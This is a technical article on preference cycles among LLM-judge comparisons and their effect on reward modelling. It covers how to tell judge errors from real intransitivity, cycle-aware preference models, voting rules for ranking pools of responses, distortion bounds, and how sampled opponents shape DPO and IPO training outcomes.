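A judge that is wrong on 10% of comparisons produces a cycle among three responses 9% of the time. A judge that decides by coin flip produces one 25% of the time.

A pool of four responses has six pairs. If the judge makes a single mistake, it creates a cycle only if the two responses are not neighbors in the true order, which is the case for three of the six pairs. A mistake between neighbors just swaps them, without creating a cycle. At a low error rate e, the share of pools with a cycle is therefore about 3e. The exact calculation, over all 64 possible sets of results, gives 5.0% for an error rate of 1.7% and 8.2% for an error rate of 2.9%. Very few random errors could explain every cycle in the RewardBench 2 results.

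But a low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because a judge can make many mistakes without producing cycles. With the more accurate instructions, Qwen3-32B was wrong in 14.3% of comparisons. If these errors were independent and spread evenly over all pairs, about a third of the pools would contain a cycle, but only 6.7% did. So most of its mistakes were probably consistent with each other, as they would be if the judge always preferred longer answers.

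Real cycles also add little to the number of cycles recorded. In the running example, with one hard vote per pair, the real cycle appears 23.1% of the time and its reverse 5.4%, for a total of 28.5%. If A beat C with probability 0.55 instead of 0.45, there would be no real cycle, but single votes would still form a cycle 25.5% of the time.

Published rates also depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of all sets of three summaries formed a cycle. But eight summaries contain 56 such sets, and 33% to 50% of the documents had at least one cycle. For fluency, one judge produced cycles in 67% of the documents. The cycles were concentrated in a few documents. In the worst document, 30.4% of the sets formed a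 cycle, about as many as random guessing would produce.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max. It counts the share of responses involved in a cycle, and it draws arrows in both directions between two responses if the verdict changes when they swap places. Suppose A and B tie in this way, B and C tie, and A beats C. The arrows lead from A to C and back through B, so all three responses count as non-transitive. Yet a judge that scored each response consistently but couldn't detect small differences could give the same verdicts. The 68% is therefore not comparable with the 5% to 8% on RewardBench 2.

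### Cycles that repetition does not remove

Disagreement among annotators can alone produce as many cycles as judging errors do. Suppose three annotators each have a random preference order over three responses and report it without error. Of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, 12 (5.6%) give a majority cycle. By the formula above, a single judge with a true order and an error rate of 5.9% produces cycles equally often.

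Disagreement among annotators is more likely to produce a cycle as the number of responses grows. Liu, Long and colleagues showed that when at least three annotators rank n responses at random, the probability of a majority cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches 1 as n increases. They obtained a bound of the same form for a model in which some responses tend to rank higher than others. Real annotators agree far more than random rankings do, so these results show that disagreement can cause cycles, but not how often it does in practice.

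Repeating the comparisons distinguishes real cycles from judging errors better than counting cycles does. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, taking the majority of five independent verdicts per pair reduces the error rate to 0.9% and the chance of a false cycle among three responses from 9% to 0.8%. A real cycle appears more often with repetition. In the running example, it appears about 83% of the time when each pair is decided by the majority of 101 votes, compared with 23% when each pair is decided by a single vote.

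Closer comparisons need more repeats. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of how often language models repeat their own verdicts, a majority of 11 votes was enough on average to match the majority of 50 votes with 95% probability. A and C are much harder to separate because preferences between them split 45% to 55%. Finding the true majority with 95% probability then takes about 270 votes.

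### Preference models that can represent a cycle

If some cycles are real, a preference model should be able to learn them. The vector model of Zhang and colleagues, the General Preference Model, does this by replacing each response's score with a list of numbers. In the simplest version there are two numbers per response. If one response has the vector (a, b) and another has (c, d), the model calculates

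s = ad − bc

and uses s in place of the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of s and nothing else, a property that mathematicians call skew-symmetry. The two probabilities therefore always add up to 1, and the model has no position bias.

For vectors of length 1, s is the sine of the angle from the first vector to the second. Three such vectors spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 70% (s = 0.87). If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a − c, which is the Bradley–Terry model. For vectors with more than two numbers, s is a sum of several such products, with weights that depend on the prompt. With enough numbers per vector, the model can represent any preference matrix whose entries lie strictly between 0 and 1.

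The underlying language model runs once per response, as it does for a Bradley–Terry score, and comparing all pairs then takes only simple arithmetic.

Two numbers per response can't represent the running example, in which A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D. A response loses only to vectors in the half circle behind its own, and three vectors that form a cycle never fit into one half circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* contains a proof for the reverse case, in which one response beats every member of a cycle. Representing this case takes at least four numbers per response, and for any fixed vector length, there is some cycle for which such a response can't be represented.

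The solution proposed there is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, or HRC, which adds an ordinary score:

s(i,j) = r(i) − r(j) + c(i,j)

Here r is a single score per response, as in Bradley–Terry, and c is a product of vectors, as in the General Preference Model. A response can score high enough to beat every response in a cycle, or low enough to lose to all of them.

The running example can be split in the same way. Each response's score r(i) is its average log-odds, log(P/(1−P)), over the whole pool, where P is its probability of winning a comparison and the comparison with itself counts as zero. The scores are 0.71 for A, 0.30 for C, 0.10 for B and −1.11 for D. The scores alone predict that A beats C 60% of the time. The cyclic part for this pair is −0.62, which lowers the prediction to the correct 45%. Each response's cyclic parts add up to zero, so they favor no response overall.

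Both models do much better than Bradley–Terry on artificial cycles but only a little better on most ordinary test data. The table compares Bradley–Terry with the best version of each model. The smaller model is Gemma-2B and the larger is Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | Bradley–Terry | Model that can represent cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial cycles, smaller model | 50.0% to 62.9% | 100% (General Preference Model) |
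| RewardBench, smaller model | 74.85% | 82.29% (General Preference Model) |
| RewardBench, larger model | 90.56% | 91.90% (General Preference Model) |
| RewardBench 2, smaller model | 55.93% | 57.63% (HRC) |
| RewardBench 2, larger model | 70.10% | 70.95% (HRC) |

The artificial cycles come from a data set that rates responses separately on honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions. No fixed order can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so Bradley–Terry could not have scored much above 67%. The result confirms that the General Preference Model can represent a cycle, but it is not evidence that human preferences contain many cycles. When another response beat every response in the cycle, HRC learned faster than a General Preference Model with four numbers per response and ended up more accurate. A General Preference Model with two numbers per response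 failed to learn the cycle.

On RewardBench 2, HRC beat the best alternative, the General Preference Model, by 1.23 points with the smaller model and 0.85 points with the larger, where the General Preference Model scored 56.40% and 70.08%. These gains are hard to attribute to cycles. The test questions mostly have known right answers, so there may be few real cycles to find, and the gains may instead come from the extra numbers making the model more flexible. Removing single components of HRC, such as the rule that vectors have length 1, changed its score by −1.1 to +0.6 points, about as much as the whole gain.

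The size of HRC's cyclic part also doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are. The ranking and cyclic parts separate cleanly only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model the vectors averaged (0.13, −0.51), so some of the ordinary ranking had probably ended up in the cyclic part.

### Several orderings in one judge

A single judge may also switch between several consistent orders, as Regenwetter and colleagues argued about people. Testing this idea requires a stricter notion of transitivity. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, distinguishes three grades. Suppose i beats j and j beats k, each at least half the time:

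- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that i beat k at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires that i beat k at least as often as in the closer of the other two comparisons.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that i beat k at least as often as in the more lopsided of the two.

In the running example, weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C at least 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, respectively. A beats C only 45% of the time, so the example violates all three. Win rates under a Bradley–Terry model always satisfy the strong form.

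Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether seven open-weight models satisfy the strong form. The models compared 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model judged every pair many times, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

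To find out how many violations noise could explain, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve in which an item's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two items' win rates and never falls as that difference grows. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from this curve. In nearly all cases, the real data had significantly more violations than the simulated data. The real data still had more when the researchers analyzed each combination of instructions and order separately, so pooling them doesn't explain the result.

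This is strong evidence against a single score plus independent noise, but not every violation is a cycle. If A beat B 70% of the time, B beat C 60% and A beat C 65%, the strong form would fail even though the order is clearly A, B, C. But some of the violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

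Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five orderings. For each comparison, the model picks an ordering at random, with fixed weights, and chooses a response using that ordering's Bradley–Terry scores. Sometimes it flips a coin instead. From the fitted weights they calculated an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight. For Gemma 4 31B, this number was 1.00 on the car dilemmas and 3.12 on the jokes. For people, it was 2.57 on the car dilemmas.

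The factual tasks show that a persistent cycle need not be a real preference. City populations have a true order, yet OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 on them. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st in its main ordering and third in two others with a combined weight of 41%. Such confusion is an error, even though it can violate transitivity repeatedly and won't go away when the question is repeated.

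The evidence for several orderings is weaker than the evidence against a single ordering. Chawla and colleagues left out all comparisons of some pairs and predicted them from the rest. The mixture of orderings usually predicted them as well as or better than a single ordering, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemmas. On the jokes, the task most like comparing a chatbot's responses, the gain was small or absent. Chawla and colleagues also note that noise shared between comparisons could look like several orderings, and that no independent evidence yet confirms that the orderings exist inside the models.

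### Testing for transitivity

Most statistical tests assume that preferences are transitive and look for evidence against that assumption. The classic Kendall–Smith test, for example, counts cycles of three. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed more sensitive tests for comparisons that record a margin as well as a winner, and found previously unrecognized cycles in real data. But such tests can miss real cycles when there are too few votes.

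Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the assumption. His test presumes that weak transitivity fails, so rejecting that presumption is positive evidence that the preferences are transitive. For three responses with n votes per pair, it works as follows:

1. Take one of the two possible cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.
2. For each comparison in which the majority went against this cycle, let x be the share of votes for the cycle's direction and calculate 2n × [x ln(2x) + (1−x) ln(2(1−x))]. Add up the results.
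3. Do the same for the reverse cycle and keep the smaller total.
4. Conclude that the preferences are transitive if this total exceeds 4.23, which limits false conclusions to about 5% when n is large.

For a larger pool, the test uses the smallest total among all sets of three and keeps the same threshold. In simulations with 100 to 900 votes per pair, the rate of false conclusions stayed close to 5% even in the least favorable case.

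If the votes match the running example exactly, all three majorities agree with the cycle, so the total is zero, and no number of votes at those percentages would be enough to conclude that the preferences are transitive. If A had instead beaten C by 55 votes to 45, the total would be 1.00, still far below the threshold of 4.23. At the same percentages, reaching the threshold would take 423 votes per pair.

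Failing this test doesn't prove that a cycle exists, either. To show that one does, all three majorities have to be larger than chance would explain, so the closest pair determines how many votes are needed. C's 55% win rate against A becomes significant at the 5% level, in a one-sided test, only after about 270 votes. Anyone who picks out a cycle because it appeared in the data also needs new votes to test it, because the original votes are biased toward the cycle they were used to select.

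### What to do with a cycle

Hundreds of votes per pair are too expensive for every training prompt. Developers can instead examine a sample of the cycles and set a rule for each combination of judge and type of prompt:

1. Repeat the three comparisons with the same judge, with its sampling randomness switched on. Eleven votes per pair are a reasonable start, with more for close pairs.
2. Show each pair in both orders equally often. A judge that always picks the first response will produce a perfect cycle if it sees A before B, B before C and C before A, and repeating the comparisons in those orders will only confirm it.
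3. Repeat the comparisons with an unrelated judge, preferably people, and analyze the votes both separately and together. If each judge has a consistent order and only the combined votes form a cycle, the cause is disagreement between judges.
4. Test the cycles that remain, using fresh votes.

A cycle that disappears with more votes or when the responses are shown in a different order was an error, and removing it is reasonable. If a cycle persists for only one judge, or if the question has a right answer, it is better to correct or replace the judge. A cycle that persists because people disagree or value different qualities is worth keeping, and training then needs a method that doesn't depend on a single ranking.

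When it remains unclear whether a cycle is real or a judging error, as it will for many cycles, using averaged soft probabilities is safer than deleting the cycle. In the running example, an entry of 0.45 for A against C records a nearly even comparison and has only a small effect on either response's win rate, even if the true value is 0.55.

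## Turning pairwise results into a ranking

When majority preferences form a cycle, any ranking must override at least one of them. Voting theory has many rules for choosing which to override, and four of them recur in work on language models. Each of the four gives a different result for the explanations of inflation.

### Four rules applied to one pool

Sorting by win rate is a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. Dividing a response's total by the number of voters and by K−1 gives its win rate. The twenty annotators from the first section give A 41 points, C 35, B 32 and D 12, so the Borda order is A, C, B, D.

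The Copeland rule ranks responses by their number of majority wins, regardless of margin. In the running example, A, B and C tie with two wins each, and D has none.

The Kemeny rule selects the order that contradicts the fewest individual votes. Twenty annotators each judged six pairs, for a total of 120 votes. The order A, B, C, D contradicts 37 of them, C, A, B, D contradicts 39, and the win-rate order A, C, B, D contradicts 41. The Kemeny ranking is therefore A, B, C, D, which goes against only the narrowest majority in the cycle, C's 11 to 9 over A. If we count only which response won each pair and ignore the margins, the rule produces a tie, because three orders contradict one majority each.

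Finding the Kemeny order is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the pool grows. This hardly matters for a pool of eight, since a computer can check all 40,320 orders. Liu and colleagues note in *Voting with the Graph* that the Kemeny order is the most probable true order if one exists and random noise explains the disagreements. That assumption matters more than the computing time, because this argument for the rule no longer applies if the cycle is real.

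The equilibrium policy gives probabilities instead of an order.

| Rule | Result for the running example | Always puts a Condorcet winner first? |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate (Borda) | A, C, B, D | No |
| Majority wins (Copeland) | A, B and C tied, then D | Yes |
| Least disagreement (Kemeny) | A, B, C, D | Yes |
| Equilibrium policy (maximal lottery) | C 0.571, A 0.286, B 0.143, D 0 | Yes |

### Calculating the equilibrium

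D gets probability zero, because A does better than D against every possible opponent. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the other three.

No response may win more than half of its comparisons against this mixture, or an opponent that always gave that response would beat it. The mixture wins exactly half of its comparisons against itself. Each response in it must therefore win exactly half as well, since one below half would need another above half to balance it. Subtracting one half from every entry in the matrix turns this condition into three equations:

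- For A: 0.20b − 0.05c = 0
- For B: −0.20a + 0.10c = 0
- For C: 0.05a − 0.10b = 0

The first gives c = 4b and the third gives a = 2b. The probabilities add up to 1, so b = 1/7, a = 2/7 and c = 4/7. D wins only 19% of its comparisons against this mixture.

C gets the largest share even though A has the highest win rate. In a three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, and A's win over B has the largest margin. If A beat B 80% of the time instead of 70%, A's share would fall from 0.286 to 0.222 and C's would rise to 0.667. C beats A, so the mixture must include more of C when an opponent has more reason to choose A. The shares are therefore a poor basis for ranking responses by quality.

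Larger pools need a linear program, which standard software solves quickly for a few dozen responses.

### A fitted reward gives the same order as the win rate

Ranking responses by the fitted Bradley–Terry scores from the first section gives the same order as counting wins if every pair appears equally often in the data. This holds even when the preferences contain cycles and the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

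The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in any score no longer improves the likelihood. Setting the derivative for response i to zero gives

sum over j ≠ i of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(i) − r(j)))) = sum over j ≠ i of P(i,j)

On the left is the number of wins that the model predicts for i, and on the right the number that i actually has. Now add ½ to both sides, as if i had also tied with itself. The left side becomes f(r(i)), where

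f(t) = sum over all j of 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − r(j))))

This function is the same for every response and always rises with t, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has more wins.

In the running example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.63 for A, 0.29 for C, 0.13 for B and −1.05 for D. These scores give A a 62% chance of beating B, 58% of beating C and 84% of beating D, for a total of 2.05 expected wins. The true rates are 70%, 45% and 90%, which also add up to 2.05. The model mispredicts all three of A's win rates but matches their total, which alone determines A's rank.

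Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929, and credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with restating the result for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The result also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward depends on how much more probable a response is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with enough data, this reward orders responses by win rate.

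Ranking a pool by win rate therefore does not solve the problem of cycles by itself. Even if developers compare every pair and record a cycle, sorting by win rate produces the same order that a scalar reward would have. Any advantage has to come from something other than the ranking, such as better judgments, fresh comparisons of the model's current responses, or a training method that uses more of the matrix than its row averages.

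The equivalence assumes that each response's score can be set independently, but a real reward model calculates all its scores with one set of parameters, so raising one score shifts others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best fit can score a response below one that every annotator likes less. This can't happen with win rates calculated directly from the pool if each annotator has a consistent order, because the unanimously preferred response wins the direct comparison and does at least as well as the other against every other opponent.

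*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) compared a learned reward model with a learned pairwise judge. Both were trained from the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same data, and each selected from 128 responses per prompt. Against answers that people had preferred, the reward model's top choice scored 64%, an equilibrium over the pairwise judgments scored 68%, and a random response scored 47%. The test changed both the judge and the selection rule, so the four-point difference may come entirely from reading two responses side by side.

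### Choosing a Condorcet winner

If one response beats every other, three of the four rules always choose it. Copeland ranks it first because it has K−1 majority wins and every other response has fewer. A Kemeny order also ranks it first, because if it were any lower, swapping it with the response directly above would change only that pair and contradict fewer votes. The equilibrium policy gives it all the probability.

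Ranking by win rate does not guarantee that an option that beats every other will come first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people are asked for their favorite color. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue is the first choice of a majority and beats each of the other colors 3 to 2. But red has a higher win rate, 70% to blue's 60%, because all five people prefer red to green.

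A Condorcet winner still always has an above-average win rate, because it wins more than half of its comparisons and the average win rate in any pool is exactly one half. By the same reasoning, a response that loses to every other response has a below-average win rate, so it can never come first.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues then trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons between the colors. After standard training with a reward model, it answered red almost every time. After self-play training aimed at the equilibrium, it answered blue almost every time. With three people whose preferences form Condorcet's cycle, the self-play version gave each color about a third of the time, while the reward-trained version always answered green, even though green had no more support overall than the other two. This is a toy problem with only three one-word answers, but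 it confirms that the difference between the rules can show up in the trained model's answers.

Red could still be the right answer, because no one ranks it last and two people in five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe win rate as a rule that rewards broad acceptability, but also report the standard complaint that it favors bland options over distinctive ones. A developer of a general-purpose chatbot may well want broad acceptability. The case for blue is stronger when the responses are incompatible policies and the majority ought to decide.

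*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that common practice already avoids the problem. If developers reduce each pair to its majority verdict before fitting the scores, the scores follow the Copeland rule, and a Condorcet winner comes first. Many data sets contain only one label per pair, so each pair is already a win or a loss. The paper offers this as a reason standard training works well despite its theoretical flaws.

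But one person's label may differ from the majority preference. Suppose a randomly chosen person labels each pair of colors. Red wins both of its comparisons with probability 1.0 × 0.4, or 40%, and blue wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. A single label per pair puts red first more often than blue, and the guarantee applies only to the recorded labels. For the guarantee to apply to the population, each pair needs enough labels to establish the majority preference.

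### How much satisfaction a rule can lose

All four rules work from the preference matrix, which doesn't record how much anyone cares. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the problem with summaries. Three groups of equal size rate a long, a medium and a short summary:

| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

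If each group chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. It has the highest win rate and is the Condorcet winner, so every rule in this section ranks it first, even though it has the lowest average rating.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large such losses can become. In their model, each annotator gives every response a utility between 0 and 1. The probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is given by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to β times the difference in utility. A larger β makes the annotator more likely to choose the response with higher utility. When the difference is 1, the largest possible, the annotator picks the better response 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5.

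A rule's distortion is the highest average utility that any response offers, divided by the average utility of what the rule selects, in the population where this ratio is worst. A distortion of 1 means no loss. The results depend on one number:

c = β / (4s − 2), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

It is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5, and for large β it is close to β/2.

- The equilibrium policy has a distortion of exactly c.
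- Win rate has a distortion of at most c², which is 6.42 at β = 5. For large β it is at least about β, or twice that of the equilibrium.
- When each annotator compares only one pair, no rule of any kind can guarantee less than c in large pools.

A small example shows why some loss is unavoidable. At β = 5, let 20% of annotators value response X at 1 and everything else at 0, and let the other 80% value X at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority's strong preference for X cancels the majority's mild preference against it, so every comparison splits 50 to 50. Yet X has an average utility of 0.20, while each other response has 0.08. With one comparison per annotator, no rule can identify X as better from the votes.

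The equilibrium's bound follows from a single inequality. For two policies x and y with average utilities U(x) and U(y),

P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ (β/4) × U(x) − (s − ½) × U(y)

Let x be the equilibrium policy and y the response with the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against anything, so the left side is not negative. Rearranging gives U(y)/U(x) ≤ (β/4)/(s − ½) = c.

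The win-rate proof uses the inequality twice because the winner by win rate may lose to the best response directly. The proof instead compares each of them with the average opponent, and each comparison can multiply the bound by c. If there are no exact ties, the same inequality also limits Copeland's distortion to at most c², because the response with the most majority wins beats every other response either directly or through one intermediate. Any response it didn't beat in either way would have more wins. When a Condorcet winner exists, Copeland and Kemeny choose the same response as the equilibrium and have its bound of c.

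These are worst cases, and they don't predict the loss in an ordinary population. Still, they favor the equilibrium policy by the measure of average satisfaction, where a scalar reward might seem strongest.

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy can widen the gap between the equilibrium and standard reward training. Gölz and colleagues proved that the equilibrium keeps its distortion bound of c when compared with policies that are no further from the reference policy, while the distortion of standard reward training can grow exponentially with β. Their example of exponential growth uses comparison data that mostly involve a response the reference policy hardly ever produces. They leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, which is closer to ranking a freshly sampled pool.

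### Deleting the comparisons that close a cycle

Topological Consensus Rewards, the method that Liu and colleagues propose in *Voting with the Graph*, removes cycles before calculating a reward. It relies on the view that most cycles are judging errors, and works as follows:

1. The judge compares every pair, and the method draws an arrow from each winner to its loser. A tie gets no arrow.
2. The method builds an order step by step. A response with no remaining losses goes to the front, and one with no remaining wins goes to the back. If neither kind exists, the response with the largest number of wins minus losses goes next.
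3. It deletes every arrow that points from a lower response to a higher one.
4. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the arrows that are left.

The order in step 2 is a quick approximation to the Kemeny order for hard votes. In simulations with a true order and independent errors, 85% of the deleted comparisons were mistakes, compared with 20% of all comparisons. Accuracy rose with pool size, from 76% for eight responses to 92% for twelve.

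Small pools give the method much less information. In the running example with majority verdicts, the method ranks D last. A, B and C then have one win and one loss each among themselves, so a tie-break decides which goes first, and it may depend only on the order in which the program lists the responses. If A goes first, the order is A, B, C, D, the method deletes C's win over A, and the rewards are 2, 1, 0 and −3. If B goes first, B gets 2, C gets 1 and A gets 0. Plain wins minus losses would have given each of the three a reward of 1.

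An isolated three-way cycle always ends this way, because its responses have equal win counts. If the listing order is random, the rewards within the cycle still average out to those from the plain count, but any single update favors one response over another arbitrarily. In a pool of four with no tied comparisons, every cyclic result leaves at least one choice to tie-breaking. Soft probabilities would help, since they show that C's win over A is the narrowest in the cycle. Liu and colleagues mention weighting comparisons by the judge's confidence as a possible extension.

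They tested the method by training Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They then evaluated the trained models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 judging the answers. Each figure is the mean of five runs, reported with its standard deviation.

| Source of the reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Separate score for each response (pointwise) | 48.4 ± 0.9 |
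| One ranking of the whole pool by the judge (listwise) | 49.4 ± 1.2 |
| Win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

Comparing responses in pairs clearly helped, as all four pairwise methods scored at least two points above the pointwise and listwise ones. The evidence that deleting comparisons helps is weaker. A t-test on the 1.3-point difference between win rate and Topological Consensus Rewards gives a p-value of about 0.09, before correcting for the number of methods.

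Comparing HodgeRank with win rate gives an idea of the noise in the results. HodgeRank finds the scores whose differences best fit the wins and losses by least squares. When the judge has compared every pair, each response's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the pool size. The training method, GRPO, rescales each pool's rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. After rescaling, HodgeRank and win rate give the same rewards if a tie counts as half a win. Yet the models trained on them score 0.9 points apart, more than the 0.4 points between HodgeRank and Topological Consensus Rewards.

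Other results favor the method more. In a further test, it beat win rate by 0.8 to 1.7 points under all four sets of judging instructions. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, it led 52.5 to 51.9. Deleting a random comparison from each cycle scored 51.6, no better than leaving the cycles in. The method plausibly gives a small real gain, but most of the benefit came from using pairwise comparisons at all.

### Selecting from 64 responses

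A ranking rule can also improve a model's answers without training. The model samples many responses, a judge compares them, and the user sees the one that the rule selects. Hosseini and colleagues compared two such methods. Best-of-Nash calculates the Nash equilibrium over the sampled responses and draws one response from it. Borda Best-of-N returns the response with the highest win rate.

Both methods used the same 64 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same 8-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then compared each selected response with a reference answer in both orders, and a draw counted as half a win. Each data set supplied 100 prompts.

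| Data set | One random response | Highest win rate | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

Selection raised the scores by 10 to 25 points, while the choice between the two rules changed them by 1 to 3 points. Hosseini and colleagues attributed this small difference to the preference matrices, in which the response with the highest win rate was also a Condorcet winner in 73.8% of the pools. In those pools, the equilibrium puts all its probability on that response, so both rules select it.

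Any difference between the rules must come from the quarter of pools without a Condorcet winner, roughly 26 prompts per data set. That is too few to establish a three-point gap, and Hosseini and colleagues report no error margins. The equilibrium was ahead on all three data sets, which is mildly encouraging. The 73.8% figure also comes from a single preference model. Matrices built from the votes of people who disagree could have a Condorcet winner less often, which would make the choice of rule matter more.

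Hosseini and colleagues also proved that, with enough samples, the gap between the policy Best-of-Nash selects and a true equilibrium is at most three times the product of the preference model's typical error and a measure of coverage. That measure is at least as large as one divided by the probability of the model's rarest response. A language model's rarest response is extremely improbable, so the bound is too loose to be useful. It does reflect a practical limit, since selection can't return a good response that the model never samples.

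Ranking a pool of responses for every answer a user receives takes a lot of computation. A pool of 64 has 2,016 pairs, and the model has to generate 63 responses that no one will read. Training on the rankings moves this computation to a stage that developers run once.

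## How the choice of opponents changes the ranking

A win rate is always measured against particular opponents. So far, each of the four explanations of inflation has appeared in the pool once, but a real model produces some answers much more often than others.

### One answer sampled five times

Suppose the model writes eight explanations. Five are versions of C that the judge can't tell apart, and A, B and D appear once each. Two versions of C beat each other half the time, and all other probabilities stay as they were. B's win rate is now

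(0.30 + 5 × 0.60 + 0.70) / 7 = 0.571

A has 0.550, each version of C has 0.536 and D has 0.200. B has risen from third place to first, although no pairwise probability has changed. B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C only 45% of the time, so each extra C favors B over A. A and B tie when the pool contains four Cs, and B leads when it contains five or more. Extra copies of A would favor C instead, and C would come first in a pool with eight As.

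The other two rules that produce an order are just as sensitive to the choice of opponents. In this table, a tie between two copies counts as half a majority win.

| Rule | C appears once | C appears five times |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate (Borda) | A, C, B, D | B, A, C, D |
| Majority wins (Copeland) | A, B and C tied, then D | B, C, A, D |
| Least disagreement (Kemeny) | A, B, C, D | B, C, A, D |
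| Equilibrium policy | C 0.571, A 0.286, B 0.143 | The same, with the five Cs sharing 0.571 |

Exact copies of a response don't affect the equilibrium policy, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are. If one version of C beat the other four 50.1% of the time, and all five did equally well against the other responses, that version would get C's entire probability of 0.571 and the other four would get none. A tiny bias in the judge could then determine which wording the model learns.

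Whether B's rise is a mistake depends on the purpose of the ranking. If the aim is to beat what the model usually says now, C should count five times, because users get C five times as often. Self-play relies on this kind of win rate. But if the five copies come from how someone assembled a data set, B's first place doesn't reflect its quality.

### How opponents shape the trained policy

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked out what the choice of opponents does to one round of training. They studied Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't assume Bradley–Terry preferences. Let μ be the distribution that supplies the opponents. IPO looks for the policy π that maximizes

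P(π beats μ) − (1/β) × KL(π, π_ref)

KL is a standard measure of how far π has moved from the reference policy π_ref, and a larger β makes moving cheaper. The solution has a simple form:

π(i) is proportional to π_ref(i) × exp(β × w(i)), where w(i) = sum over all j of μ(j) × P(i,j)

Here w(i) is response i's win rate against μ, counting a response matched against itself as half a win. Training multiplies each response's old probability by the exponential of its win rate, so the probability of the response with the highest win rate increases by the largest factor.

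With β = 10, a reference policy that gives A, B, C and D equal probability, and equally common opponents, the trained policy gives A 55%, C 26%, B 18% and D 1%. If C makes up 62.5% of the opponents instead, the trained policy gives B 38%, A 32%, C 28% and D 1%. In practice, the reference policy often supplies the opponents. C would then start at 62.5% and rise only to 66%, while B would rise from 12.5% to 18%, the largest proportional gain.

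Other training methods also depend on the choice of opponents. With enough data, a freely fitted Bradley–Terry reward orders responses by their win rate against whatever distribution supplied the comparisons. Chen and colleagues proved that DPO's solution is the same for every sampling distribution only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If a data set consists almost entirely of one pair, the fit has to match that pair's preference probability. A solution that stays the same for every data set must therefore match every pair's probability, which is possible only if the preferences follow Bradley–Terry. For any other preferences, collecting more data from the same source won't remove the source's effect on the solution.

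It also matters whether the two responses in a pair are chosen independently. Gölz and colleagues proved that when they are not, the distortion of standard reward training can be unbounded even if β, here the sharpness of annotators' choices, stays fixed. The equilibrium's guarantee holds however the pairs are sampled.

### When the order survives a change of opponents

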